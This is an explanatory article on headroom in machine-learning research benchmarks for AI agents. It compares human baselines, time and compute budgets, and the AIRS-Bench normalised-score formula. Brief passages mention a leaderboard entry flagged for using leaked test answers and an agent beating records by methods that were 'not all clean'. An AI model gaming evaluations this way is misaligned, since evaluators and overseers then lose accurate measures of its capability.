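# How much room machine-learning research benchmarks leave between AI agents and human experts

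## What saturation and headroom mean for research agents

A research agent is a language model and a controlling program that together write and run machine-learning experiments without human help. Since about 2024, companies and universities have published many benchmarks for these agents. Each benchmark is a fixed set of research tasks with an automatic scoring rule and a human result for comparison. Headroom is the gap between the best agent's score and either that human result or the highest score possible on the task. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when no headroom is left, though they use the word in several different ways.

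The scaffold is the program around the model. It controls how the agent searches, runs code, and keeps or drops attempts. The choice of scaffold makes a large difference, as tests in a February 2026 benchmark from researchers at Meta, Oxford and University College London show. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents, pairing six language models with three scaffolds. In the "one-shot" scaffold, the model writes a single program and submits the result. In "ReAct", the model works in one continuous sequence, repeatedly writing down a thought, issuing a command and reading the result. In the "greedy" scaffold, the model drafts several programs and the scaffold picks promising ones for it to debug or improve, building a tree of candidate solutions over the day.

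OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b submitted a scorable answer in 17% of its one-shot runs and 84% of its runs with the greedy scaffold. Some of that gain probably comes from time, since a search can use the whole compute budget and a single attempt can't. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, scaffold and budget, as does any headroom calculated from it.

An agent's score also depends partly on luck. The same agent can do well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next, so researchers make many independent attempts, each called a run, or seed.

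### How AIRS-Bench works

An AIRS-Bench task consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric. One task uses SICK, a collection of sentence pairs. The agent must decide whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, and the metric is accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right. The agent receives a description of the problem, the training data, the test questions without their answers, and the scoring script. It gets no starting code and is told nothing about the best published method or its score. It has to write a program that trains a model, apply that model to the test questions and submit a file of predictions.

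Each run lasts 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia. Lupidi and colleagues ran every agent at least ten times on every task. At the full budget, that comes to 4,800 GPU-hours for a single agent, which explains why the benchmark is small. According to Lupidi and colleagues' survey, MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science contests from the website Kaggle, allows 24 hours on a single weaker A10 chip. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that human experts also attempted, allows eight hours on up to six H100s. Because these budgets differ, a gap between agents and human experts on one benchmark doesn't translate directly into a gap on another.

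AIRS-Bench compares agents with the human record, meaning the best human result known for a task. (Papers usually call this the state of the art, or SOTA.) It started from the leaderboards of Papers With Code, a website that tracked published results, and looked for datasets with a record set between 2020 and 2025. It checked each record against the paper it came from, confirmed that the metric and the test data matched, and replaced the number if it found a better one. This produced about 100 tasks from some 85 papers and datasets. AIRS-Bench then cut the pool to 20 tasks from 17 papers, choosing a subset that kept each agent's average score and rank close to those on the full pool. Five of the 20 tasks concern molecules, four are question answering and three are time-series forecasting. The rest cover other work with text, code and one set of school-level maths problems.

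Lupidi and colleagues found that agents beat the human record on four tasks and fell short of it on the other 16. Even on those four, the agents scored below the maximum possible, and the researchers concluded that the benchmark is "far from saturated".

| Task | Metric | Human record | Best agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK, relation between two sentences | accuracy (higher is better) | 0.905 | 0.931 |
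| SICK, similarity of two sentences | rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to | accuracy (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Rideshare, forecasting hourly data | mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 |

The count of four makes the agents look better in one respect, because a task counts as beaten if a single run by any of the 14 agents exceeded the human record. The best runs on the four beaten tasks came from three different agents, and only about 1.6% of all results exceeded the record. An agent that beats the record once in ten or more attempts has shown that it can do so, but it is too unreliable to depend on.

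In another respect the count is probably too harsh. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, two sizes of gpt-oss, Meta's Code World Model (CWM) and Devstral, a small coding model. None of these was among the strongest models in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already out. The paper measures the headroom above these 14 agents, which is a lower bar than the headroom above the best agents anyone could have built that month. (A month later *AIRA_2* (2026) reported a system that got past the record on 11 of the 20 tasks, not all of them by clean methods.)

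Some of the headroom was also deliberate. Lupidi and colleagues favoured tasks that were not yet saturated and withheld starting code to make them harder. This was sensible, because a benchmark that agents already do very well on is of little use, but it means the gap at launch partly reflects how the designers chose and set up the tasks.

### Three meanings of "saturated"

The ceiling of a task is the best possible score, such as 100% accuracy or zero error. The human reference is the human result a benchmark compares agents with, which on AIRS-Bench is the human record. The amount of headroom depends on which of the two it is measured against. On the first SICK task, the best agent run beats the human record by 2.6 percentage points, so there is no headroom left by that measure, but it is still 6.9 points short of the ceiling.

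"Saturated" is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that help to develop AI, uses the word for benchmarks on which models score close to 100%, which is saturation at the ceiling. In practice the ceiling is often below 100%, because test sets contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions, as Anthropic notes. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the example of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in which about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. If SICK had errors at a similar rate, most of those 6.9 points would be out of reach for anyone. The error rate is rarely known for research tasks, so a claim about distance from the ceiling usually depends on the unstated assumption that the answer key is right.

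Other writers use "saturation" to mean that agents have caught up with people. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a response to a forecast of AI progress, discusses when RE-Bench will saturate, which it takes to mean a score of 1.5, the forecasters' estimate of the best human's level. RE-Bench scores can go higher than 1.5, so a benchmark saturated in this sense may still have plenty of room above the human reference.

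Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and those models score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Their definition doesn't depend on human performance. They point out that human baselines are often missing or badly measured, and that models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another, so the benchmark remains useful for comparing them.

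These meanings can differ widely. Suppose four benchmarks all measure accuracy, with a maximum score of 100 and a human record of 80, and each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

| Invented benchmark | Scores of the best three agents | Ceiling reached? | Human record reached? | Leading agents tied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 91, 84 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 88, 82, 75 | no | yes | no |
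| C | 61, 60, 60 | no | no | yes |
| D | 70, 60, 50 | no | no | no |

An agent that reaches the ceiling has also matched the human record, because nobody can score higher than the ceiling. Otherwise, the answers are independent of one another. Someone who cares about human parity would retire benchmark B, while someone who wants to compare next year's agents would keep it. Benchmark C has 19 points of headroom to the human record, but it can't show which of the three leading agents is better. Akhtar and colleagues would call C stagnated rather than saturated, since better models may later get clearly different scores on it. The distinction makes little difference to anyone choosing between the agents available now.

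At its launch, AIRS-Bench resembled D overall but was more like C among the top agents. The AIRS-Bench paper bases its claim of "far from saturated" on the ceiling and the human record, and the tested agents were indeed well short of both. But the benchmark barely separated the best agents. On a normalised score, where 0 is the weakest result on a task and 1 is the human record, the top three averaged 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391. The first two ran the larger and the smaller version of gpt-oss in the same scaffold, and Lupidi and colleagues describe them as on par. The benchmark separated agents easily further down the list, where the weakest averaged 0.02.

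### What people infer from headroom

These distinctions matter beyond benchmark design because people draw larger conclusions from the scores. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes benchmarks as the dominant way of judging how close AI agents are to automating AI research.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% or greater chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. He bases this on shrinking headroom across many benchmarks and on what AI companies are already doing with their models. One of his examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the benchmark's authors declared it solved.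 Clark grants that any single benchmark has flaws, so he relies mainly on the overall trend.

AI developers also use remaining headroom as reassurance. They justify releasing a model partly by showing that it falls short of some dangerous level of ability, and a low score on a hard benchmark is a convenient way to show this. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, explains how this has stopped working. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks, so few hard ones remained to make the result precise. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60. Replacing the lost headroom is expensive, since two human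 attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Anthropic had the same problem when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

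Even where a benchmark has plenty of headroom, low scores are good evidence that agents lack an ability only if the agents had a fair chance to show it. Lupidi and colleagues suspect that agents would have done better on some AIRS-Bench tasks with more time or compute. They also saw agents do worse because they submitted the final answer in the wrong form or failed to save intermediate results. A better scaffold might fix much of this, which would close some of the measured gap without making the underlying model any better at research.

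High scores may overstate agents' research ability because the tasks may leave out the hard part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and found that the agents completed the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Arguments from headroom, in either direction, have two steps. The first is to infer that agents trail people in real research by an amount comparable to the gap in benchmark scores. The second is to predict when agents will catch up, by assuming that the gap in research capability will keep closing at about the same rate as the gap in scores.

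## Which human result the agents are measured against

"Human level" has no fixed meaning in this field. Benchmark designers have compared agents with entrants in public contests, experts who worked for a set number of hours, and the best published results. An agent can be well past one of these standards and still fall far short of another.

Two results from late 2026 show how much the choice of comparison affects how capable the same model appears on broadly similar work. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution on each of 100 research problems from several sciences, then compared the outcome with an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) instead measured how much of the distance from a working baseline to the best possible score each agent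 covered on 45 AI-research tasks. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has covered 63 of the 89 points available, or 71%. Claude Opus 5.5 covered about a quarter of the distance. The tasks differ, so difficulty may explain part of the contrast.

### Contest entrants

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. In a Kaggle contest, teams build models that make predictions on a dataset, and the site ranks them on a leaderboard. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished contests, dropped those organised by community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the final 75 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting model training time. They rated 38 as medium and 15 as high, meaning that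 a solution would take more than ten hours.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. For those contests, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They looked up where the agent's score would have fallen on the original leaderboard. The agent and the human teams therefore often answered different test questions, although Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored about the same on both sets.

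The headline number is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal of any colour. Kaggle's medal rules depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of entrants |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of entrants |

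A bronze medal can thus mean beating 60% of the field in a small contest or 90% in a large one. The sliding scale is meant to make medals equally hard to win in every contest, on the theory that large contests attract more casual entrants. Chan and colleagues chose medals because they wanted a demanding target. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests, but 10% to 40% of the teams in any single contest win one. A perfect MLE-bench score would therefore mean doing well in every kind of contest, but not necessarily being the best in any of them.

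In the first tests, in October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle problems. It earned a medal in 16.9% of its attempts and beat the median team in 29.4%. It averaged seven gold medals across the 75 contests, while Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five. The comparison with Grandmasters favors the agent, because it had 75 chances to collect its medals and, as Chan and colleagues add, often had newer technology than the original contestants.

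Scores have risen substantially since then. The early entries in this table come from the public leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository, *mle bench*, and the last two come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Agent | Main model | Time per contest | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
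| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The leaderboard lists o1-preview at 17.1%, while the original paper reports 16.9%. AIBuildAI-2 has also reached 70.7% in 24 hours. The leaderboard includes a higher score, 77.8% for Disarray, but marks it as having used leaked test answers. The maintainers list four contests in which the files supplied to agents reveal the answers or nearly reveal them. Four contests account for 5.3 points, more than the gaps between several neighbouring systems.

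The best agent misses a medal in about a quarter of the contests, but how much room that leaves depends on which human result it is compared with. Given 48 hours, Pro² Agent beat the median team in 84% of contests but reached gold in only 25.3%. MARS+, an earlier system, won fewer medals overall (62.7%) but more golds (33.8%). Pro² Agent is therefore closer to human level if the standard is competent work across many problems, while MARS+ is closer if the standard is matching the best people.

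Medals also lose information, because an agent that just misses bronze counts the same as one that comes last. The alternative is a percentile rank. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports a "beat ratio", the average share of human competitors whom the agent outscored. *MLE-World* (2026) ranks agents by percentile, as AIRA_2 does, and shows that medals can be misleading. No submission won gold on 12 of its 17 tasks, and one task with a small leaderboard accounted for more than half of all golds. One method beat another by 9.8 points on gold medals but lost to it by 4.4 points on average percentile. Percentile seems the better choice for comparing agents, but in three MLE-bench contests the top and median scores are almost identical, so a trivial improvement can move an agent past half the competitors.

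The human contestants and the agents also work under different conditions. Contestants often had weeks or months, and many used their own hardware. They could usually submit up to five times a day and see a score on the public leaderboard, whereas the agents' checking tool only confirms that a file has the right format. But some of the contests are very old, and agents can use newer tools. Two of the audio contests, on birds and right whales, date from 2013, and an agent can now download pretrained models that nobody had then. It isn't obvious which side gains more overall, but the agents' advantage from newer tools grows every year because the human scores are fixed.

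### Experts with a fixed number of hours

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, avoids the problem of old tools by having human experts attempt the same tasks as the agents. Its seven tasks are mostly about training and programming language models, and METR collected 71 human attempts of eight hours each. Everyone starts with working code and, on most tasks, can check their score as they go. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this feature with messier research work. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and 1 matches a strong solution that METR prepared.

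METR's first results came out differently depending on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | experts scored about twice as high as the best agents |

The 32 hours are a total across separate attempts, of which METR kept the best. Experts made four attempts of eight hours each. A person who spent all 32 hours on one solution might have scored higher or lower.

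The choice of time limit partly determines whether agents or experts score higher. The agents write code almost immediately, while an expert spends much of the first two hours reading and setting up. Since the score counts improvement over the supplied code, an expert who has just begun to experiment is still close to zero, and an agent can easily score four times as high. Later, the experts begin to benefit from what they have learned about the problem. The 2024 agents gained less from extra time, so the experts overtook them.

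Starace and colleagues saw the same pattern in PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. Each attempt is scored on the weighted share of items it satisfies on a detailed checklist, which the benchmark's designers wrote with each paper's authors. For the human baseline, they recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours.

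The human figure is the best of three attempts, while the figure for o1 is an average over three runs, which favours the humans. The participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the comparison is between an agent working alone and an expert with the AI tools of early 2025. This is a reasonable standard, since it's how researchers work, but the baseline will rise whenever someone repeats the exercise with newer tools.

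Later agents have come closer to the human score of 41.4%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) reported averages of 33.7% for its AiScientist system and 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The remaining gap of about eight points is only a rough guide, because the human score covers three papers while the new scores cover all 20, and a different language model did the grading. The April agents are also no longer the strongest. On *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark that spans many disciplines, GPT-6-Astra averaged 59% in partial credit, though it scored above 90% on only 13 of 93 tasks.

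*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 93.0% for the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev. This score can't be compared directly with the PhDs' 41.4%, because Code-Dev is a cheaper variant that grades only whether the code looks right. The human score also covers running the code and checking the results. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025 but only 24.4% on the full benchmark.

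RE-Bench's crossing point in 2024 is also a poor guide to present agents. According to *BixBench3* (2026), the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, grew from minutes in 2024 to 16 hours or more in 2026, at least twice the eight hours of a human attempt on RE-Bench. The estimate comes from other tasks, so it doesn't translate into a RE-Bench score, but an eight-hour expert is probably no longer a hard target. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. This problem directly affects fixed-hours baselines, which need ever longer human attempts to stay useful.

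### The published record

AIRS-Bench takes its human reference from the literature, so it needs no new human attempts, but nobody controlled the conditions under which people produced those results. The reference is the best result among everyone who worked on a dataset, with whatever time and hardware they had.

Using the best human result as the reference sets it above ordinary expert performance, and how far above depends on how many people tried. Suppose that competent attempts at a dataset are normally distributed around 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of three attempts will then average about 82.5%, and the best of a hundred about 87.5%, even though the researchers are equally skilled in both cases. An agent that scores 85% would beat the typical best of three but not the typical best of a hundred.

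Beating a record on a neglected dataset is weaker evidence than it looks. The task files that Lupidi and colleagues wrote give the record's score, year, venue and paper, but have no field for how many teams competed or how much compute the winner used. Checking for better published scores guards against choosing the wrong paper, but it doesn't help where few people have competed, or where researchers have moved on to other datasets without applying newer methods to this one.

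The age of the records is a related problem, because AIRS-Bench drew them from 2020 to 2025, when the available models improved greatly. The SICK similarity record dates from 2024. The record for SVAMP, a set of school-level maths problems, is dated 2026, the year of journal publication. The preprint came out in 2024, so even a correct date may be misleading about when the work was done.

Older records should generally be easier to beat, since the agents can use ideas and pretrained models that came later. In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues let the agents use pretrained models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, but the newest model in the selection they stored locally to avoid download limits was from 2021. The SVAMP record belongs to a method for getting large language models to solve word problems better, so the human researchers may well have had much stronger models than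 the agents did. If a record dated from 2020, the agents would instead have the stronger models. Both kinds of task count equally towards the total of four records beaten out of 20.

An agent that beats a dataset's record has done better than any earlier published result on it, which is a real achievement if the dataset was popular and the record recent. But the agent does not necessarily outperform today's experts. To compare them, someone would have to give current researchers the same task, the same tools and a day to work on it.

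Xuan's benchmark partly fixes this by evaluating the expert solution under conditions comparable to the agent's, which removes much of the doubt about unequal hardware. On average, the two strongest agents surpassed the expert solutions within the first two hours. But an expert solution is a fixed method. A person with the same 12 hours and starter code could adapt that method to the problem, as the agents did, and might also beat the expert solution.

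### One score against several references

In an invented example, an agent gets 76% of the answers right on a classification task that people have also attempted under various conditions.

| Human reference or ceiling | Accuracy | The agent, at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Median contest entrant | 71% | 5 points above |
| One expert, eight hours | 74% | 2 points above |
| Best of four experts, eight hours each (32 in total) | 80% | 4 points below |
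| Published record | 91% | 15 points below |
| Ceiling | 100% | 24 points below |

A developer could advertise this agent as better than most human contestants and better than a typical expert given a working day, a sceptic could reply that it is 15 points short of the state of the art, and both would be right. Which row matters depends on the question. The eight-hour expert is probably the most relevant row for deciding whether a company could hand routine modelling work to the agent, while the record is the most relevant for judging whether the agent can advance the field.

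The choice of human result also affects how close agents appear to be to human parity. If next year's agent scores 82%, it will beat the best of the four experts but still be 9 points below the record.

### Matching time, compute and money

Even after choosing a human result as the reference, a fair comparison requires agents and humans to have similar resources, and "similar" is hard to define. Time is difficult to match, though it seems the easiest resource to compare. The PaperBench participants worked part-time and had up to four weeks to use their hours, so they could think about the problem between sessions without recording that time. Their recorded hours did include periods when the computer was running an experiment unattended.

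Extra time seems to help agents more than it did in 2024. Chan and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 24 to 100 hours per contest, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes another recent agent, reports medals in 35 of the 75 contests within four hours and in 54 by the end. Pro² Agent went from 53 medals to 57 when its time doubled, but it had only one run at each time limit, so luck could account for some of the difference. If the trend is real, it may no longer be true that humans win given enough hours, and researchers would need new human data at long time limits to find out.

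Compute made little difference to the early agents. GPT-4o won medals at about the same rate with no GPU, one GPU or two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second. Newer systems run on much better hardware. The benchmark's single A10 is only a recommendation, and reported results come from runs ranging from 12 hours on an old V100 to 24 hours on two H100s. MARS scored 56.0% on one A100, and MARS+ scored 62.7% with the same language model on two H100s. The rise from 17% to 76% therefore reflects larger machines as well as better agents, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

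Giving humans and agents equal budgets would heavily favour the agents. METR's estimate of more than a million dollars for 3,200 hours of specialists' time is over $300 an hour, or roughly $15,000 for one 48-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper. Chen, Chen and colleagues report an average cost of $33 per paper for GPT-5.5 in Codex. At those prices, one human attempt costs as much as about 450 agent attempts, or somewhat fewer if GPU rental is extra. Agent costs have also fallen quickly. In 2025 a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400 in model fees, and in 2026 AiScientist scored higher for $12 per paper.

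Should an agent then get hundreds of tries against one human try? Counting the best of several runs can change a result dramatically. Chan and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a contest and c of them earned medals, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no medal at all. With 2 medals in 16 attempts, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but a set of eight contains at least one medal 77% of the time. Across all the contests, o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. ScienceFlow gains much less from pooling. Its 54 contests with a medal in any run come to 72.0%, and its average for a single run is 70.2%.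 It had only three runs per contest, but the small difference suggests that recent agents succeed more consistently.

In the invented example, the agent's 76% might be an average over ten runs, the best of which scored 82%. Reporting that best run would put the agent ahead of the four experts. The comparison would be partly fair, since the experts' 80% is also the best of several results, but the agent would have had ten tries to the experts' four. Comparing the agent's best run with the single expert's 74% would be harder to defend.

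Pass@k uses the test answers to identify successful attempts, but an agent working on a new problem doesn't have those answers. It has to choose which attempt to submit by checking each one on data it already has, and it can choose badly. When Chan and colleagues graded GPT-4o's best solution every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a winning program with a worse one.

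## The normalised score and how its scale shapes the gap

The 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench use different metrics, so an average of the raw results would be meaningless. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, while the error on one of the molecular tasks is measured in thousandths of an electronvolt and has no upper limit. Lupidi and colleagues use a normalised score that puts every task on one scale, with the worst agent result at 0 and the human record at 1. The best agent averaged 0.402, about 40% of the way to the human record on this scale, but another reasonable formula would have given a noticeably different percentage for the same runs.

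### How the formula works

For an agent with result s on a task, the normalised score is

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_record) − φ(s_min)), with φ(s) = −log10 |s − s_opt|.

Here s_opt is the ceiling, which is 1 for accuracy and 0 for an error, s_record is the human record, and s_min is the worst scorable result from any run by any agent. The function φ is the negative logarithm of the remaining error, which is the distance between a result and the ceiling, so better results score higher. The fraction divides the agent's progress from the worst result by the distance from the worst result to the record, both measured on the φ scale, and it exceeds 1 if the agent beats the record.

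A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so only the ratios between errors matter. If e is the agent's remaining error, the formula becomes

NS = log(e_min / e) / log(e_min / e_record).

The score is the number of times the agent has halved the worst run's error, divided by the number of halvings it takes to reach the record. Cutting wrong answers from 40% to 20% raises the score by the same amount as cutting them from 2% to 1%.

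The record accuracy on the first SICK task is 0.905. Suppose the worst run had an accuracy of 0.50. Its error of 0.50 must be halved 2.40 times to reach the record's error of 0.095. An agent with an accuracy of 0.80 has an error of 0.20, which is 1.32 halvings below the worst run's, so it scores 1.32 / 2.40, or about 0.55. A linear scale uses the same formula with φ(s) = s. On that scale, the agent is 0.30 above the worst run and the record is 0.405 above it, so the agent scores 0.30 / 0.405, or about 0.74.

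| Accuracy | Log scale | Linear scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (assumed worst run) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.905 (human record) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.931 (best agent run on SICK) | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 1.23 |

The log score is always lower than the linear score between the worst run and the record, and always higher beyond the record. A log scale therefore makes agents that trail the record look further behind and those that beat it look further ahead.

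### The February 2026 scores

The table below gives the normalised score of all 14 agents, along with their valid submission rate, which is the share of runs that ended in an answer the benchmark could score, averaged over the tasks. A run without such an answer gets a normalised score of 0. The last column divides each agent's score by its valid submission rate, which gives roughly its average score over valid runs.

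| Agent | Normalised score | Valid submission rate | Score per valid run (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy gpt-oss-120b | 0.402 | 80.0% | 0.50 |
| Greedy gpt-oss-20b | 0.400 | 84.0% | 0.48 |
| Greedy o3-mini | 0.391 | 85.6% | 0.46 |
| Greedy GPT-4o | 0.309 | 78.1% | 0.40 |
| ReAct CWM | 0.302 | 91.0% | 0.33 |
| Greedy CWM | 0.287 | 73.5% | 0.39 |
| Greedy Devstral | 0.179 | 50.0% | 0.36 |
| ReAct GPT-4o | 0.178 | 79.5% | 0.22 |
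| One-shot o3-mini | 0.171 | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| One-shot gpt-oss-120b | 0.161 | 32.5% | 0.50 |
| One-shot gpt-oss-20b | 0.077 | 17.0% | 0.45 |
| One-shot GPT-4o | 0.057 | 18.3% | 0.31 |
| One-shot CWM | 0.041 | 12.3% | 0.33 |
| One-shot Devstral | 0.018 | 5.8% | 0.31 |

The 0.011 gap between first and third place is too small to mean much, since Lupidi and colleagues found that the choice of 20 tasks alone changed agents' averages by up to 0.02.

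The paper gives conflicting averages over all 14 agents. Its chart of normalised scores shows 0.212, but the caption gives 24.1%. For valid submissions, the text and chart give 55.1%, while the caption gives 59.3%. The lower figures match the plain averages of the 14 agents' published numbers, so they are probably correct.

Lupidi and colleagues also sorted the tasks by average score and divided them into four groups of five. They repeated this on a linear scale in an appendix. The tasks rank differently on the two scales, so the groups don't contain the same tasks. The bottom row is the average of the four groups.

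| Group of tasks | Log scale, all agents | Log scale, greedy agents | Linear scale, all agents | Linear scale, greedy agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| All 20 tasks | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Scoring the same runs on the linear scale raises the average agent's score from 0.21 to 0.33, and the average greedy agent's from 0.33 to 0.47. The remaining gap is still large enough to support the claim that AIRS-Bench was "far from saturated", but its size depends on the scale, so a figure for the gap is hard to interpret unless the scale is also given.

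The scale also affects comparisons between scaffolds. The two ReAct agents average 0.24 on the log scale, well behind the greedy agents' 0.33. On the linear scale they average 0.43 and are only slightly behind. (The ReAct agents used just two of the six models, so neither comparison is a clean test of the scaffolds.)

### The zero point depends on the worst run

In the worked example, the worst run had an accuracy of 0.50, which set the zero point of the normalised score. If someone then tests an agent that guesses at random among the three possible answers, the zero point drops to that agent's accuracy of 0.333. A lower zero point pulls every normalised score closer to 1, so the agent with 0.80 accuracy rises from 0.55 to about 0.62 and the agent with 0.931 accuracy falls from 1.19 to 1.16, although neither agent has changed.

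The real zero point for SICK may be lower still. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) lists raw and normalised results for each AIRS-Bench task, and its numbers for SICK imply a worst accuracy of about 0.15. This is well below random guessing, so the run that set the zero point was probably broken. With that zero point, the agent with 0.80 accuracy would get a normalised score of 0.66.

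The problem is much worse on tasks where the error has no upper limit. One task is to find the free energy of small molecules, and the human record is an error of 7.53. An o3 agent's best run had an error of 17.6, more than twice the record, but the agent still got a normalised score of 0.97. The published scores imply that the worst run on this task had an error of around 10 trillion. Compared with that, 17.6 and 7.53 are almost the same, even on a log scale.

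On a web traffic forecasting task, the state-of-the-art error is 0.622. The best run by Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent had an error of about 470 billion, yet its normalised score was 0.188, almost a fifth of the way to the state of the art. The score is misleadingly high only because another run's error was several hundred times larger.

These extreme runs also change how much an improvement adds to the score. Halving the error adds the same amount anywhere within a task, but that amount differs between tasks. It is about 0.32 on SICK but only about 0.024 on the free-energy task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent cut the record's error by similar proportions on the two tasks, 30% on SICK and 26% on free energy, but scored 1.16 on the first and 1.01 on the second. The benchmark's average therefore gives improvements on some tasks far more weight than similar improvements on others,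 depending on how badly each task's worst run failed.

A moving zero point also makes it harder to compare results over time. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and sets the zero point at the worst score observed across all agents. If researchers update it whenever a new agent does worse, the older agents' scores change too. Averages calculated at different times are comparable only if they use the same worst scores.

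A fixed zero point would solve most of this. The AIRS-Bench task file for the maths task SVAMP already contains an estimated worst score of 0, so the designers had a fixed value available for at least that task. An error measure with no upper limit has no worst possible value, but its zero point could be set at the result of a simple method, such as always predicting the average. RE-Bench similarly sets its zero at the score of the code it supplies.

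### Some of the gap is unreliability

The best agent submitted a valid answer in about 80% of its runs. Since the failed runs scored 0, the valid ones must have averaged about 0.50 for the overall score to be 0.402. Failed runs account for about 0.20 of the 0.60 gap between the agent and the record, and weak results in valid runs account for about 0.40.

However, fixing the failures wouldn't recover the full 0.20. If every run submitted an answer and the runs that now fail did as well as the others, the agent would average about 0.50. This would close only a sixth of the gap, and perhaps less if the failures are mostly on hard tasks.

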